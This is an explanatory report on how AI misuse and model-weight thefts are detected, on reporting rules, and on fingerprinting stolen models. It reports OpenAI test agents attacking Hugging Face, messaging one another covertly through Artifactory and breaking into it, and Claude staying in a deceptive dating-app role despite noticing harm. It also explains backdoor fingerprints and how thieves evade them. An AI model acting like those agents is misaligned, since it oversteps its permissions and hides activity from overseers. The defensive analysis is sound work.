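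Analysts who take malware apart sometimes find an even more direct link. Malware that calls an AI model while it runs needs a way to reach the model, such as an API key hidden in the program. The analyst can give that key to the provider, which can look up the account. If a criminal used a model only to write the malware, the program contains no key and may not show which model the criminal used.

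Outside researchers and an AI provider sometimes see different parts of the same attackers' work. In July 2026 Microsoft published a description of a method for infecting hotel guests' devices through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Anthropic found that a group of suspected Russian spies had used Claude in operations that relied on the same method, and it could see the group planning operations and improving its software. Anthropic doesn't say whether Microsoft's work helped it find the group's Claude accounts.

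The provider's own detectors can catch misuse before there is a victim, when outsiders would have little to report. Anthropic stopped several influence operations before they had gained an audience. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that was secretly giving dozens of researchers access to American models.

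Classifiers do much worse when each request looks innocent. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. These characters talked to at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. The company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was charging users who thought they had met a real person. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic checked, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

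Some users began to suspect they were talking to a machine, and the company kept track of which ones. But even a user who was certain couldn't have known the machine was Claude, and would more likely have complained to the app store or a bank than to Anthropic.

### When the attacker is the owner's own model

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which a victim noticed an AI-driven attack before the model's owner did. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first recorded action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July 2026 and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. If the attack began on 9 July rather than 11 July, OpenAI took 11 days instead of nine to connect it with its own models.

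Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine activity in its security records. It detected the break-in because several signals, taken together, indicated an attack. The OpenAI models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), so there was plenty of evidence to find. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

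Hugging Face publicly warned of the attack on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, and had also told the police. Its staff had reconstructed the attack from the records, but they could not tell whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test with some of their safeguards reduced, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports.

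AI companies' safeguards also hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' systems blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. The blocked requests were false positives that did unusual harm, because they impeded people collecting evidence that a model's owner would need.

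OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. In May, according to OpenAI, its agents were sending one another messages through Artifactory, a program that stores software for other programs to install. In early July they broke into it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work.

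These warnings concerned the models' behavior and did not show that another company would become a victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the 19 July alert. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents during tests and slowed some research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

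In the similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, the victims gave the owners no such help. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Google appears to have learned of the problem from its testing partner, Irregular. An owner that relied on complaints would have missed Anthropic's cases.

A testing partner, or an announcement by another AI company, can therefore be more useful than a victim's report. Either can show the owner what kind of failure to look for in its own records, even when no victim knows that anything has happened. This helps only if the owner has kept those records and is willing to search them.

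### Missing and misleading reports

Even a victim who notices the harm may blame the wrong model. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another company's model, while stealing the customers' Anthropic login details. Conversely, customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes received answers from Claude without knowing it.

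Small losses often go unreported. Suppose a thief has 1,000 stolen keys and spends $20 a month on each. A customer who usually pays $400 now pays $420, which wouldn't trigger an alert set at twice the normal bill, and few customers would investigate it. The thief still gets $20,000 worth of use every month. The provider is more likely to notice than any one customer, because it can see similar prompts arriving on 1,000 unrelated accounts.

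Some reports are honest mistakes. A company may think someone has stolen its key when one of its own AI agents has been stuck in a loop all night. Other reports may be lies, since a customer who has overspent can avoid the bill by claiming theft. A provider can check some of these claims by comparing the disputed requests with the customer's earlier ones. If the disputed requests came from the usual address and continued the usual work, theft is less likely, but a thief may have taken over the customer's machine.

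The person making a report may also be the attacker. A member of the suspected ShinyHunters network claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Even if the flaws were real and needed fixing, the companies had reason to ask how the person had found them.

Providers can act fastest on reports that include something they can match to their own records, such as an API key, a network address with an exact time, or a captured prompt. Decoy operators and malware analysts can often supply one of these. A user of a fake dating app usually has only screenshots of a conversation, but these might still help if they show a passage long enough to search for and the provider has kept the text.

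## How have thefts and leaks of models come to light?

At least three AI companies have lost control of a model's weights because somebody posted the files online: NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In the other public cases, outsiders or employees took design secrets, read business records or used a restricted model, but nobody has reported that they got the weights. An owner can limit some of those losses by closing accounts and changing passwords, but it can't take back a copy of the weights.

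### Weights posted online

NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and makes pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched a new image model, an intruder got into its online code storage. The source code and the model's weights soon appeared as a public download. NovelAI dated the break-in to 6 October and told its users within days. The download would have alerted the company even if it had not noticed the intruder.

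On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak required no break-in and happened after the weights had left Meta's systems, so the company's internal monitoring could have shown only downloads by approved people. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but by then many people had their own.

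In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. He called the leaked copy "watermarked", which suggests that Mistral had planted a fingerprint in it.

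Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the posting, but the employee may have copied the weights much earlier. Mensch said the main training had finished on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. If the employee copied the weights soon after that, the copying went undetected for about four months.

All three leaks came to light quickly because someone wanted other people to have the files, so they are a poor guide to how long a theft would go unnoticed if the thief kept the files private.

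### A break-in that OpenAI kept private

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star.

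OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that they decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement, and that the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government.

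The New York Times reported the break-in on 4 July 2024, at least 14 months after the staff meeting, citing two anonymous people. OpenAI knew by April 2023 about the break-in, which had happened earlier that year, so it took at most four months to detect it. It may have taken much less, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed what alerted it or when. Measuring detection by the publication date would give a lag of well over a year.

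The break-in led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, to write to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI is easiest to defend if the company was right about who the hacker was. But the FBI was better placed to check this, and it might have seen the same hacker in other companies' systems.

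### Linwei Ding and the Beijing conference

As a Google engineer, Linwei Ding worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

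The dates in this table come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading confidential files to a personal account | Nothing, though it logged employees' file transfers |
| 2 May 2023 | Finished this series of uploads, which came to more than 1,000 files | Nothing |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched a new company to investors at a conference in Beijing | Nothing |
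| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Detected this upload by 8 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that the files were a record of past work, and signed a statement that all copies were gone | Only about the December upload |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | That Ding was leaving |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing pitch, searched the logs and found the earlier uploads |

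Google's monitoring detected the December upload within six days. It had missed the earlier uploads for a year, partly because Ding changed the form of the files before sending them. Google discovered those uploads 587 days after the first one and 241 days after the last. The longer delay is about three times the mean time IBM reports for identifying a malicious insider.

Google could have discovered the earlier uploads at the time of the December alert, but it didn't, and Ding kept access to the network for another three weeks. Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the statement that no copies remained.

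Google learned what had happened in Beijing 35 days after the conference. The indictment doesn't identify who told the company. Google suspended Ding's access and searched its old logs, which already contained the evidence. The same day, investigators watched security footage and found that a colleague had been making it look as if Ding was at the office in the United States. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

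An employee who uploads some files and has a plausible excuse may be innocent, and so may one who is looking for investors. Google had much stronger grounds for suspicion once it knew that Ding had done both. But he had resigned three days before Google heard about the conference, and a thorough check on a departing engineer who had recently broken the rules might have found the uploads anyway.

The first estimate of the loss was also too low. When police arrested Ding in March 2024, about ten weeks after Google found the uploads, prosecutors counted more than 500 files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The February 2025 indictment doubled that figure. Ding's lawyers failed to persuade the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating a breach of company rules as a crime,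 arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

### Strangers using Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to just over 40 selected organisations to use its hacking skills for defence. A small group on a private Discord channel was using the model the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026).

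One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group also used information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to help guess where the model was hosted. The theft of ordinary business information from one company thus made it easier to misuse another company's model.

Bloomberg first reported on 21 April that a Discord group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The group had given Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* notes that Anthropic had found no evidence that its own core systems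 were affected. The group used the model, but there is no sign that it copied the weights.

Anthropic found out about the access within 14 days, because it was already responding to the story on 21 April, but it hasn't disclosed exactly when. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, which suggests that Anthropic first found out from the reporters' questions. Owners sometimes leave an intruder's access open to learn more, as Anthropic appears to have done with MiniMax, but Anthropic would have had little reason to let strangers keep using a model it considered too dangerous to release.

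The group told Bloomberg that it had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Harmless requests sent through a real contractor's access are hard to identify as unauthorized. Journalists learned of the access only because the group wanted to talk about it, and a spy with the same access would have kept it secret.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup, broke into Anthropic's business systems in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Cathedral's staff attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

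The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed some sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not access the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

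Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access "the same day", which could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If access ended on the day of the alert, a real thief would have lost it just as fast. Otherwise, a thief might have kept access longer, because there would have been no report from Cathedral. Anthropic may also have needed that report to learn about the rest of the activity.

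The two companies disagree about how complete that account was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. An owner that relies on an intruder's report has to check that report against its own logs, even when the intruder is supposed to be helping.

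Cathedral reported the flaws in early October. The public learned of them about three weeks later, when The Washington Post published the story on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. During that time, Anthropic disconnected the affected services and waited for their makers to confirm the fixes. Publishing earlier could have helped other attackers, since many companies use the same software.

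### Lawsuits and arrests

Some cases become public because an owner goes to court. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, whom it accused of copying confidential files in July after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, the engineer admitted this at a meeting on 14 August, at most about six weeks after the alleged copying. xAI sued OpenAI the following month. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of that suit but allowed xAI to revise it.

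Owners can choose whether to sue. A lawsuit may force a company to describe its secrets to a court and admit that an employee got past its security, so a company that can settle privately with a former employee has good reasons to do so.

Arrests can also reveal a case, though police may not explain how the case began. The newspaper 24 Chasa mentions a person arrested in October 2026 on suspicion of bugging a conference room at OpenAI's offices.

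### Why the cases don't give a rate

This table groups the main cases by the first signal that anyone has made public.

| First known signal | Case | What got out | Owner's detection lag | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files posted online | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | About a week at most | At the same time |
| Files posted online | Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | Weights | Three days to about four months | At the same time |
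| Break-in or posted files | NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Days | Within days |
| Journalists, apparently | Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | 14 days at most | 14 days after access began |
| Internal alert, then news from Beijing | Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Chip and data-centre secrets | 587 days | About ten weeks after Google |
| Internal alert, then the intruder's report | Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and messages | Undisclosed | About three weeks after the report |
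| Undisclosed | OpenAI, 2023 | Design details | Four months at most | At least 14 months after the staff |
| Undisclosed | xAI's former engineer, 2025 | Confidential files, allegedly | About six weeks at most | Within weeks of the alleged admission |

In every known loss of weights in the table, somebody posted the files online. This doesn't show that most weight thefts end that way, because a theft in which the files stay private becomes public only if the owner discovers it and somebody then discloses it.

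Suppose owners discover half of all quiet thefts, and half of those become public within a few years. Only a quarter of quiet thefts would then appear in a table like this one. If there had been five of them, the chance that none had become public would be

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%.

If owners discovered half of all quiet thefts and a fifth of those discoveries became public, outsiders would learn of one quiet theft in ten. If ten such thefts had happened, there would still be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the lack of a known case of weight theft by spies is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

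Companies do not always disclose the break-ins they know about. OpenAI's employees and board knew about one in 2023, but the company did not tell the public, which might never have heard of it if two people had not spoken to a newspaper. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so a company with several known incidents may have better monitoring or more talkative staff rather than worse security.

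### What companies must report

Three sets of rules require some AI companies to tell a government about certain thefts. California's rules have been in force since January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The European Union's rules are a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

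| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight thefts covered | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Any unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, or transfer of them |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Five days from awareness |
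| Deadline if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public receives | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No incident report required |

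The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its provision on weights requires the developer to report a theft only if someone is hurt. Another provision might require a report if the theft led to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that the model carried out without meaningful human supervision and that caused more than a billion dollars of damage, not counting any fall in the developer's own share price.

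Under the injury condition, a developer can know that a theft is reportable only if it discovers the theft and then connects somebody's injury to the stolen copy, whose use it can't log. The victim, the police or a researcher would probably have to supply that connection. The 24-hour rule doesn't remove this problem, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident.

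SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes weight thefts that cause property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as California's law. The Senate's text of an earlier version was broader, covering any theft or escape of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a spy's theft of a dangerous model could have been reportable before anybody was hurt.

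The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires signatories to report theft of a model's weights even if no one is injured. The chapter applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, and the reporting rule covers copying by an intruder or by the model itself. Signatories must also report when they think such a breach is reasonably likely to have happened. They must update the authorities at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

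These rules would have produced few reports for the cases in the table. None of the cases involved a known death or injury, so the American provisions on weight theft would not have covered them. The European code would cover a break-in like NovelAI's if the model were large enough. It is less clear whether the code would cover a leak like LLaMA's, in which an approved recipient passed on a copy that was no longer in Meta's storage. There is no sign that the Discord group that used Mythos reached its weights, and Ding and Cathedral took data other than weights.

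The deadlines also don't speed up discovery. Suppose that Ding's files had been the weights of a model covered by all three sets of rules, and that the theft had led to an injury Google knew about. Google discovered the earlier uploads on day 587. New York's deadline would have fallen on day 590, the EU's on day 592 and California's on day 602. Replacing California's deadline with New York's would have brought the report forward by 12 days, or 2% of the total delay.

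A deadline that starts at discovery could discourage a company from looking closely at an ambiguous alert. New York reduces that temptation by starting the deadline once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The European code goes further by requiring signatories to review police reports, news, social media and research papers for signs of serious incidents. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents to them or to the authorities. Those duties could help companies detect incidents sooner.

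Members of the public can also report incidents directly to the Californian and New York offices. Neither law requires the office to pass these reports to the developer, so an outsider who finds stolen weights should contact the developer too.

The European reports could eventually provide better data on detection lag than the public cases do. A company must send each report within five days of becoming aware of the incident, and must include the incident's start and end dates as far as it knows them. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It could use the reports to estimate each lag to within about five days, and publish the median without naming any company.

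## How can an owner recognise its own model in someone else's product?

An owner that suspects a product contains its model needs evidence that will convince a court, or at least the public. If the other company has released the suspect model's weights, the owner can compare them directly with its own. If the model runs on that company's servers, the owner can only send it prompts and study the answers.

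### Comparing the weights

Measuring the distance between two models' weights doesn't reliably show whether one was derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) measured the average distance between the weights of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download, and those of other models with the same design. Three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145. One model derived from Llama 2 was at 0.7, but Llemma, a maths model made by training Llama 2 further, was at 189, so no cut-off can separate the derived models from the unrelated ones.

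A better method relies on the order of the small units inside a model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections leaves every answer unchanged. The developer starts from random numbers, which largely settle which unit ends up with which job. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that training then does not push the units into a different order, because it moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, and rearranging the units has no effect on the errors. The argument is exact only for some training methods, but the paper's test still recognised models after trillions of tokens of further training with a method the argument doesn't fully cover.

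*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently. The null hypothesis, or innocent explanation, is that their training started from separate sets of random weights. Models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was trained on the other's outputs, so the test can detect copied weights but not distillation.

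For two models of the same design, the test works as follows.

1. Take one layer from each model and measure how similar every unit in one is to every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether unit 1 has paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the results into one p-value.

Step 3 uses a standard measure called Spearman's rank correlation. For a layer with h units,

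r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h × (h² − 1)).

r is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart, and close to zero if the models are independent, because the pairing is then random. With ten units, a random pairing would match all ten correctly once in 3,628,800 attempts. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match is extremely unlikely to be luck. The p-value is valid as long as the owner trained its model in an ordinary way, whatever the suspect's developer did.

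One version of the test compares the two models' weights. Another compares their activations, the values a model's units produce as it processes text. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same random sequences of tokens and compared the resulting activations.

Researchers tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. The p-values for all 69 related pairs were extremely small, and many were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could store at full precision. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. The tests also recognised Llemma as related to Llama 2, even after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2.

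Even the plain distance between weights worked once the researchers had a suitable baseline. They shuffled Llama 2's units 99 times and measured Llemma's distance from each shuffled copy. Llemma was closer to the original Llama 2 than to any of the copies. Its distance of 189 is small for two sets of weights that have changed so much, though it is large compared with those of other models.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which is about as many as chance would produce.

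### Disguised and partial copies

A thief can defeat the basic test by reordering, rotating or rescaling the copied weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues disguised a copy of Llama 2 this way, the weight and activation tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, similar to those for an unrelated model.

The researchers' more robust test uses two sets of values that many language models multiply together, unit by unit. Anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The researchers therefore pair up the two models' units twice, once with each set, and check whether the pairings agree. The disguised copy again gave a result below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Replacing a layer's main calculation with a newly trained substitute didn't hide the copying either. The weakest of 32 such trials gave about 10⁻²⁶.

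The drawback of this robustness is that nobody has proved the result is a true p-value. It behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs, which is reassuring, but 141 pairs are too few to show how often an unrelated pair would score as low as 10⁻²⁶.

The robust test also works when the two models have different designs, and it can show which parts of one model came from which parts of the other. For example, Meta made one of its small Llama models by cutting down a larger one, and the test matched each of the smaller model's 28 layers to one of the larger model's 32. An owner could use the test on a product that contains only part of a stolen model.

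A match shows that two models share an origin, but not who copied whom. Two companies that each adapt Llama 2 will have related models even if neither copied the other. This would complicate a case over "miqu", the leaked Mistral model, because the test shows that miqu derives from Llama 2. An owner whose model builds on a shared base has to show that the suspect model also matches the changes the owner made to that base.

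The choice of test matters too. Zhang and Goldstein report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, five methods identified between 37% and 100% of the related models in a public benchmark, and their own method identified the most.

Some methods also let a dishonest accuser fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, an earlier method whose result depends on the text the tester feeds in. Choosing that text carefully raised the measured similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A neutral party should therefore choose the inputs, or both sides should agree on them before the test.

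### Planting a secret reply

An owner that cannot inspect the suspect model's weights needs a recognisable trait in the model's answers. The owner can create one before release by training its model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to 2018, when researchers began using backdoors, hidden responses that attackers plant in a model, to prove ownership.

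Xu and colleagues trained each model to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The prompts were made from fragments of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. Planting this fingerprint in a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on a single chip. The researchers then trained 11 fingerprinted models further on ordinary data, as a thief might, and checked how many of the planted replies remained.

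The version that survived best kept all ten in every case, but checking it requires part of the suspect model's weights. Another version can be checked from the model's answers alone, but its survival rate was at first between 32% and 78%. Phrasing the secret prompts more like normal conversation, and training the model only on the reply, raised this to 100% in 11 of 12 tests and 75% in the other. When the models generated text with some randomness, as commercial services often do, the average survival rates ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

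The method did less well in later tests reported in *CTCC* (2025), where further training completely removed the fingerprint from two Llama models. This was probably because the testers had planted it with a training method that changes fewer weights. Xu and colleagues had also found that fingerprints planted this way were easier to erase.

### What ten secret prompts can prove

Suppose an owner has planted ten secret prompts, and an innocent model has at most a 1% chance of giving the right reply to each. The owner decides in advance to require eight matches, which leaves room for further training to erase two. If the matches are independent, the chance that an innocent model reaches eight is at most

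45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about 4 in 10¹⁵. The 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight prompts match.

Requiring fewer matches makes an accidental match more likely but catches more damaged fingerprints. The second-to-last column of this table uses a survival rate close to the worst that Xu and colleagues found for the improved version, and the last column uses one typical of their first attempt.

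| Matches required | Chance for an innocent model | Copies caught if 87.5% of replies survive | Copies caught if 40% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 in 10¹⁵ | 88% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 41 million | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 in 9,000 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

Five matches would be a sensible requirement for most owners, because a model that wasn't copied from theirs would almost never produce that many, and a copy that had lost half its replies still could.

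All of these figures depend on the matches being independent. Xu and colleagues used the same reply for every prompt, which is risky. Suppose 1% of innocent models happen to answer any string of gibberish with "hedgehog". Each prompt still has a 1% chance of a match, but either all ten prompts match or none do. The chance of eight or more matches is therefore 1%, about two trillion times higher than if the matches were independent. Using a different reply for each prompt would remove this particular risk.

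The owner can test the 1% figure on models it knows were not derived from its own. If 300 independent attempts produce no match, the owner can be 95% confident that the false-match rate is below 1%. Sending ten prompts to each of 30 models gives 300 answers, but if all ten prompts always give the same result on a given model, these count as only 30 independent attempts. The false-match rate could then be almost 10% even with no matches.

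The prompts also have to stay secret, because a thief who learns them can train the model to stop giving the replies. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that, in experiments on a different kind of fingerprint, attackers who had the secret prompts could escape detection entirely, while those who knew only roughly how the method worked almost always failed.

Secrecy also protects innocent developers. Anyone who knows the prompts could train an unrelated model to give the expected replies and then accuse its developer of theft. An owner could also collect a rival model's odd answers and then claim to have planted them. To rule this out, the owner can leave the list of prompts and replies with a trusted third party before releasing the model. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme called Chain&Hash that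 uses cryptography to choose the fingerprints.

A secret prompt also becomes less useful each time the owner uses it, because it ends up in the suspect's logs. So an owner that expects to test many products needs many more than ten secret prompts.

### Traits nobody planted

An owner that didn't plant a fingerprint in its model before the theft can still search for prompts that the model naturally answers differently from other models. For instance, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the end of a prompt until the owner's model replies with a chosen number. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model worse.

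Natural traits that are weak evidence individually can identify a model if the owner has enough of them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* uses prompts for which the owner's model is more likely to output one word than another. Suppose an owner has 300 such prompts and an unrelated model has a 50% chance of matching the owner's model on each. It would match on about 150, with a standard deviation of about nine. A suspect that matched on 200 would be nearly six standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million tests. But shared training text can make unrelated models match more often, so the owner should measure the rate rather than assume it is half.

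*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) similarly counts matches, using prompts that lead the owner's model to a particular wrong answer. The owner records these answers privately and decides beforehand how many matches to require. If each question had only four possible answers, an unrelated model might choose the recorded one a quarter of the time. It would then match at least eight out of ten by chance about once in 2,400 tests, so the owner would need more prompts than in the hedgehog example.

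### Fingerprints that thieves try to remove

A thief who runs the stolen model on its own server controls the model's inputs and outputs, so it can block prompts that look strange, such as a string of mixed Chinese and Japanese fragments. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* reports attacks that defeated most existing fingerprints almost every time, with little loss in the quality of the model's ordinary answers. Even a fingerprint that usually survives ordinary training may therefore fail against a thief who is trying to avoid recognition.

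Two methods from September 2026 try to make an ownership test look like normal use. *From Bits to Beliefs* presents SIMPRINT, which spreads an owner's signature over the meaning of many answers. Each question looks ordinary, and the signature appears only when the owner combines the answers. *The Shape of Ownership* presents PROSE, which trains a model to organise its conclusions in private patterns when it writes about certain subjects. The owner asks natural questions on those subjects and counts how often the patterns appear.

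PROSE recognised the fingerprinted model in all 57 combinations of model and condition that its developers tried, and raised no false alarms on the models without a fingerprint. Even if the 57 trials were independent, a method that misses 5% of copies would still have about a 5% chance of recognising every one. The developers also chose the conditions themselves, so an outside team trying to remove the fingerprint would provide a harder test.

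### Comparing the full range of answers

An owner can also check whether two services give the same mix of answers to the same prompts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. For each of 25 prompts, their test collects about ten answers from the service and about ten from the original model. It compares the answers character by character or token by token, using the same kind of calculation as Liu and colleagues' detector for suspicious traffic. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, the two models are probably different.

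At a 5% false positive rate, this test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, such as compressed or watermarked versions. It detected every substitution of a completely different model except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters. In the summer of 2024, the researchers checked 31 commercial services for less than $1 per check and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's original models.

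The test is much better suited to a customer checking whether a service has changed a model than to an owner looking for a stolen copy. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are the same, so a small p-value is evidence that they differ. An owner wants to show that they are the same, and failing to find a difference is only weak evidence of that, because the test typically misses almost a quarter of altered models.

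A thief may escape detection by changing the model even slightly. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 extra examples, and after one pass through them, the test reported a difference from the original more than half the time. That result is correct, since the model had changed, but an owner who took it as evidence that the two models were unrelated would miss a copy.

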